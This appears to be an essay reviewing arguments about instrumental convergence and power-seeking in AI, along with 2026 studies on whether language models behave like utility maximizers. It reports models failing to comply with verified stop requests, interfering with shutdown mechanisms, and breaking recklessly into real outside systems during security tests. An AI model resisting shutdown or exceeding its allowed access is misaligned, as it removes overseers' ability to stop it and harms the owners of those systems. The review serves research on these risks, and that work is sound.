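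An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions and defines the agent's utility as the sum of its utilities for each region. In a region whose state the agent doesn't care about, some actions may yield at least as many resources as they use, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to build them. Taking those actions never lowers the agent's utility, and raises it if the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere. An agent that is indifferent to the places where people live may therefore still have reason to take resources from them. The result holds only if taking the resources uses up no more than it yields, so it wouldn't cover a region whose defenders could destroy more than the agent gained.

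### What would help, and what an agent will do

Bostrom moves from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes these claims from each other and from a stronger one, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that fears of catastrophe depend on the stronger claim, and that the usual arguments don't establish it. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

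Omohundro could agree with all of this. Thorstad's values include scruples, which the chess robot lacks, and Omohundro proposes putting such values into the utility function. The two therefore disagree about what the goals of advanced AI will contain. Even if those goals include concern for people, that concern must outweigh whatever the agent could gain by harming them.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar distinction and shows that it matters even for an agent with a single goal. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk. A driver with a full tank and a short trip doesn't stop for fuel either. These cases are convincing for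 brief tasks but less reassuring about long-term goals.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges Bostrom's argument that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. He reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin considers accounts on which promoting a goal is a matter of probability and accounts on which it is a matter of fit, and argues that neither kind supports the second premise.

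If promoting a goal means making it more probable, then whether an action promotes the goal depends on what the action is compared with. Seizing a data centre might make finding a mathematical proof more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than working on the computer at hand. An expected utility maximizer, however, doesn't need an account of promotion, because it compares all its options and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Sharadin's objection therefore weakens the general claim about reasons more than it weakens a calculation like the chess robot's, though it does show that such a calculation has to include the alternatives.

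### Goals drawn at random

Like Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, the counting argument depends on how the outcomes are divided. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state, D, with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, nine of the twelve outcomes follow from switching off, and three quarters of goals favour switching off. Either designers could make AI systems safe by offering them a Dreamland, or agents would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents prefer. The second is more plausible, so any estimate of how many goals favour staying on needs an argument about which differences agents are likely to care about.

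Gallow grants that an AI's desires might be random and asks what would follow. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected desirability, that desires are as likely to fall a given amount above this average as below it, and that the desirability of one world reveals nothing about another's. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. If a lottery, rather than the agent, determined whether staying on led to A, B or C, the expected utility of staying on would be the average of the three utilities, which is as likely to be below the utility of D as above it. The three-quarters figure would fall to one half, so the advantage of staying on comes from being able to choose later.

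Gallow finds three biases when an agent has more acts to choose from or will face later choices. The agent is somewhat more likely to favour acts that leave less to chance, because an average over many outcomes is seldom the highest score. It is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later and, in many simple cases, towards keeping its desires. Suppose an agent can choose between two outcomes if it keeps its desires, but will end up with a third if it changes them. If each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, two thirds of such agents keep their desires.

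These biases don't guarantee any particular act, and a bias towards having choices isn't always a bias towards survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because most possible plans begin that way. But the example depends on the safe option allowing no further choices, and staying alive usually allows them.

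A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that his models contain nothing like acquiring resources or technology. The commenter proposed a model with a million time steps, in which an agent could gain more control early and use it later. Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in that model. More plans begin by gaining power, which favours gaining it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it.

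Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He measures power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly meets this condition, since a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

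Most real options aren't nested like this, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes must choose between two powers. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of ⅓ each. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to ½ and leaves the others at ⅙ each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the veto and ⅚ from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets ⅓ from the veto and ½ from the boost. Predicting which power a random agent would probably choose therefore requires knowing more about how its goals arise.

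The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty appeals to both kinds of agent, so it avoids this problem. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive for an AI with a good chance of gaining such power, and much less predictive in a world of many comparable agents, where seeking power is risky and has other downsides. He notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's, although it often will when they want different things and neither compromises.

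All these results treat goals as random or nearly so, which Thorstad considers the wrong starting point. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder would create many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligent AI with reasonably good training to be similar. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI goals will be close to random, but he points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The models can't show whose estimate is better, because none of them represents the training that gives an AI its goals.

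## Whether today's language models behave like utility maximizers

Omohundro said his argument holds for any architecture. Language models are a test of that claim because nobody writes a utility function into them. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjust it until it gives answers that people rate highly or completes tasks such as fixing a program. Both stages use a score, but the finished model doesn't necessarily contain that score or pursue it.

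Three claims about today's language models need separate evidence: that a model's stated choices fit some utility function, that its actions in tasks fit the same function, and that it protects itself or gathers resources because doing so serves a goal. For example, a model could rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire but never act on that ranking.

### Stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred by answering A or B. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, which gave them a probability for each choice. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies around an average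 μ with variance σ², and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers *x* with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

The fitted utilities matched the choices better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples contained a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin flip. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, which a ranking alone does not require.

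Some of this fit follows automatically from how language models produce answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that a model forced to answer with a single token (a word or part of one) scores the possible answers and converts the scores into probabilities. Economists use the same formula to describe people who maximize utility with some random noise. Any single choice between A and B therefore fits some pair of utilities, so a test of utility maximization has to check whether the utilities stay the same when the other options or the wording change.

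In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test of this kind. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, so that a recession might range from very deep to mild. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They then had the tested model choose between each step and each of the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. Improving an outcome should never make a coherent model less likely to choose it over the same statement. The main score is the percentage of the 3,000 combinations of ladder and statement in which this holds at every step.

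| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

With reasoning on, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the GPT-5.4 family, this mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning scored higher than both larger models without it, and the mid-sized Mini scored higher than the full model both with and without reasoning. But reasoning made little difference to Nemotron and Opus and lowered GLM-4.5's score, so the evidence for its importance comes mainly from one family. The effect of size is also hard to isolate, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones.

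Both studies can be right, because they set very different standards. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether one ranking summarizes choices among outcomes that mostly have little in common. Ajayi and colleagues ask whether choices follow the order of seven close variants, and one reversal fails the whole ladder. If each of the six steps had an independent 8.5% chance of reversing, only 0.915⁶, or about 59%, of the ladders would pass, which is roughly GPT-5.4's score. Across all the models, a curve that moves in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in choices on average. The pass rate is lenient in one respect, since a model that picks the rival at every step also passes. Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had notably flat curves.

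The reversals are still real inconsistencies. When GPT-5.4 with reasoning compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99.4% of the time, so it could tell which was better. Yet it can prefer an improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, which is the kind of cycle that makes a money pump possible. A utility function predicts most of these models' stated choices but gets many close comparisons wrong.

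### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time. But the models didn't have to act on these answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. The models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

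More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (correlation −0.67). Excluding the six models that most strongly favored option A or option B regardless of content weakens the correlation to −0.60, and a rank-based test no longer shows a clear trend. For professional tasks, the same exclusion leaves a correlation of only −0.25. The link between capability and consistency therefore looks real for questions but doubtful for professional tasks.

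An expected utility maximizer should also do better work when good work raises the chance of an outcome it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the stated choices of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving people from a terminal illness, if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know the outcome at stake compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low.

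The entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and letting the models reason did not help on the essay task. The models could have done better work, since a direct instruction to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Quality fell when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so the models were not simply ignoring the prize, as they might have if they did not believe in the sponsor. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which may explain why that prize affected quality and the others did not.

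Preferences do predict some of what models do. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. This is awkward for the utility picture, because a player's own payoff is what economists usually assume the player cares about.

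### Consistent and random errors

Another approach looks at how models fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should miss in the same direction each time, whereas a muddled one should miss in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

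Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct result, and variance measures how much the results scatter. Suppose a program scores 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. A model whose programs always fail has an error of 1, all of it bias. If half its programs pass, bias² and variance are both 0.25, so half of the error is random. If nine in ten pass, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so 90% of a much smaller error is random. A better model's errors can therefore be more incoherent.

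One study tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, coding and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random. Harder problems take longer, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same problem: errors in the longer half of a model's attempts were more random than those in the shorter half, though accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random, but this trend was noisy.

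Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This does not quite follow from their measurements, because errors can be random even when the goal is stable. A chess player can blunder in a different way each game while always trying to win. The tasks also had clear right answers, so the training had little chance to teach a wrong goal, and the researchers expect bias to outweigh random error where developers specify the goal badly. The results are still evidence against the view that models maximize precisely over a long series of steps. Averaging many attempts reduces random error, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

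### Shutdown and reckless task pursuit

The chess robot resisted being unplugged because it could win more games if it stayed on. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do anything similar by inserting a request to stop into recorded software work and counting how often a model failed to comply. It tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 trials. The instructions named a trusted operator, and the model could check whether the request came from that operator.

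On two coding benchmarks, models failed to comply with requests in 0.8% of trials (SWE-bench Verified) and 3.6% of trials (Terminal-Bench 2). In trials based on real developers' sessions, the rate was 1.4%. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. An agent that cared only about finishing its task would have ignored nearly every request.

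Instructions made a large difference. In an earlier version that named no operator and gave the models no way to check who was asking, the rates on Terminal-Bench 2 were 47.5% for Qwen (11.7% in the main test), 29.1% for Kimi K3 (3.9%) and 23.0% for Fable 5 (0%). Some of the difference was probably reasonable caution about who was asking. A model that readily obeys any stop request is also easy for an outsider to stop. When the researchers planted a stop request in a file or database result, which a model should ignore, Fable 5 stopped in one of 32 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26.

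Doubt about whether the request was genuine can't explain all the non-compliance, because some models continued after confirming that it was. A tendency to put finishing the task first is a likely reason. On SWE-bench Verified, 14% of non-compliant responses mentioned that the work was nearly done and 12% prioritized the task, though about half gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one. Some models treated a warning about their token budget, the amount of text they may process, as a reason to hurry. Non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when models were told that the task had been cancelled. This suggests that the non-compliance had more to do with finishing the task than with staying on, because cancellation removes the point of finishing but would not reduce any value the models placed on survival itself.

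Instrumental convergence predicts that a model will try to keep running so it can finish its task, but a habit of working until the job is done would look the same. An experiment could separate the two by varying how much a shutdown would interfere with the goal while keeping the request the same. Resistance should increase with the stakes if the model is maximizing expected utility, but not if it is acting from simple habit.

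*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. It accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for the other twelve models count against widespread resistance, and that clearer instructions can reduce it. It also questions whether such cases show that future systems will resist shutdown when the outcome would be catastrophic.

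The low rates in *ShutdownMod* also have limits as evidence. Other language models, used as judges, easily recognized the benchmark trials as tests, although the developer sessions looked more natural. The benchmark would also count a model as fully compliant if it kept its operator from ever asking for a shutdown. Finally, the trials used only goals given in the prompt, so they can't rule out that a model would resist shutdown to pursue a goal acquired in training.

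There is less evidence about gathering resources. In Mazeika's questionnaire, larger models were generally more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, as the drive to guard goals would predict, but the questionnaire didn't require them to act on that opposition. Wang and colleagues gave models free time with web access and the ability to run programs. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. None of this resembles the chess robot's search for money and computing power, though sessions lasted at most ten turns, which left little time for resources to become useful.

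A model can do harm while pursuing an ordinary task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. After its first search missed one of the four cases, the company examined 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Calculating a rate would require knowing how many of those runs offered the same opportunity.

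The models had been asked to attack systems, so the incidents are not evidence that they sought access for purposes of their own. The incidents do show that a model can do serious damage without a hidden goal or a drive to survive. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

### Many values and no single function

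Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the search for a single utility function is mistaken. Natural selection gave animals many separate guides to survival. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. People judge a purchase by its price, safety, beauty and many other criteria, with no fixed rule for trading one against another. A complete utility function would have to cover every combination of these factors, and no physical computer could calculate it. Language models, in his view, absorb this mixture of values from human writing and take their goals from users' prompts. They have no drive of their own to survive or compete, and he concludes that the instrumental convergence argument fails.

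He is probably right that no real agent has a complete utility function, but Omohundro already allowed that real systems can only approximate one, and the drives require much less than a complete one. People have many conflicting values and still look after their health and savings, because both help with most of the things they want. A prompted task was enough to keep some models working after a genuine request to stop, so the fact that goals come from prompts doesn't rule out the drives. The preferences that Wang and colleagues found, such as the dislike of tedious work, did not come from the prompts.

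More capable systems may also become more consistent. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, give several reasons to expect this, although their subject is emotion-like states in models. Developers now train models to respond the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. Long tasks also reward a steady response to setbacks. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, however, that current models still drift from their usual character in long sessions.

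Omohundro's argument begins with a system that rewrites itself, and none of the experiments in this section involved one. So far, the pressure toward consistency comes largely from developers, who choose which inconsistencies to train away. They have a much stronger commercial reason to remove inconsistencies that make a model worse at its work than to remove a reversed preference between two hypothetical recessions.
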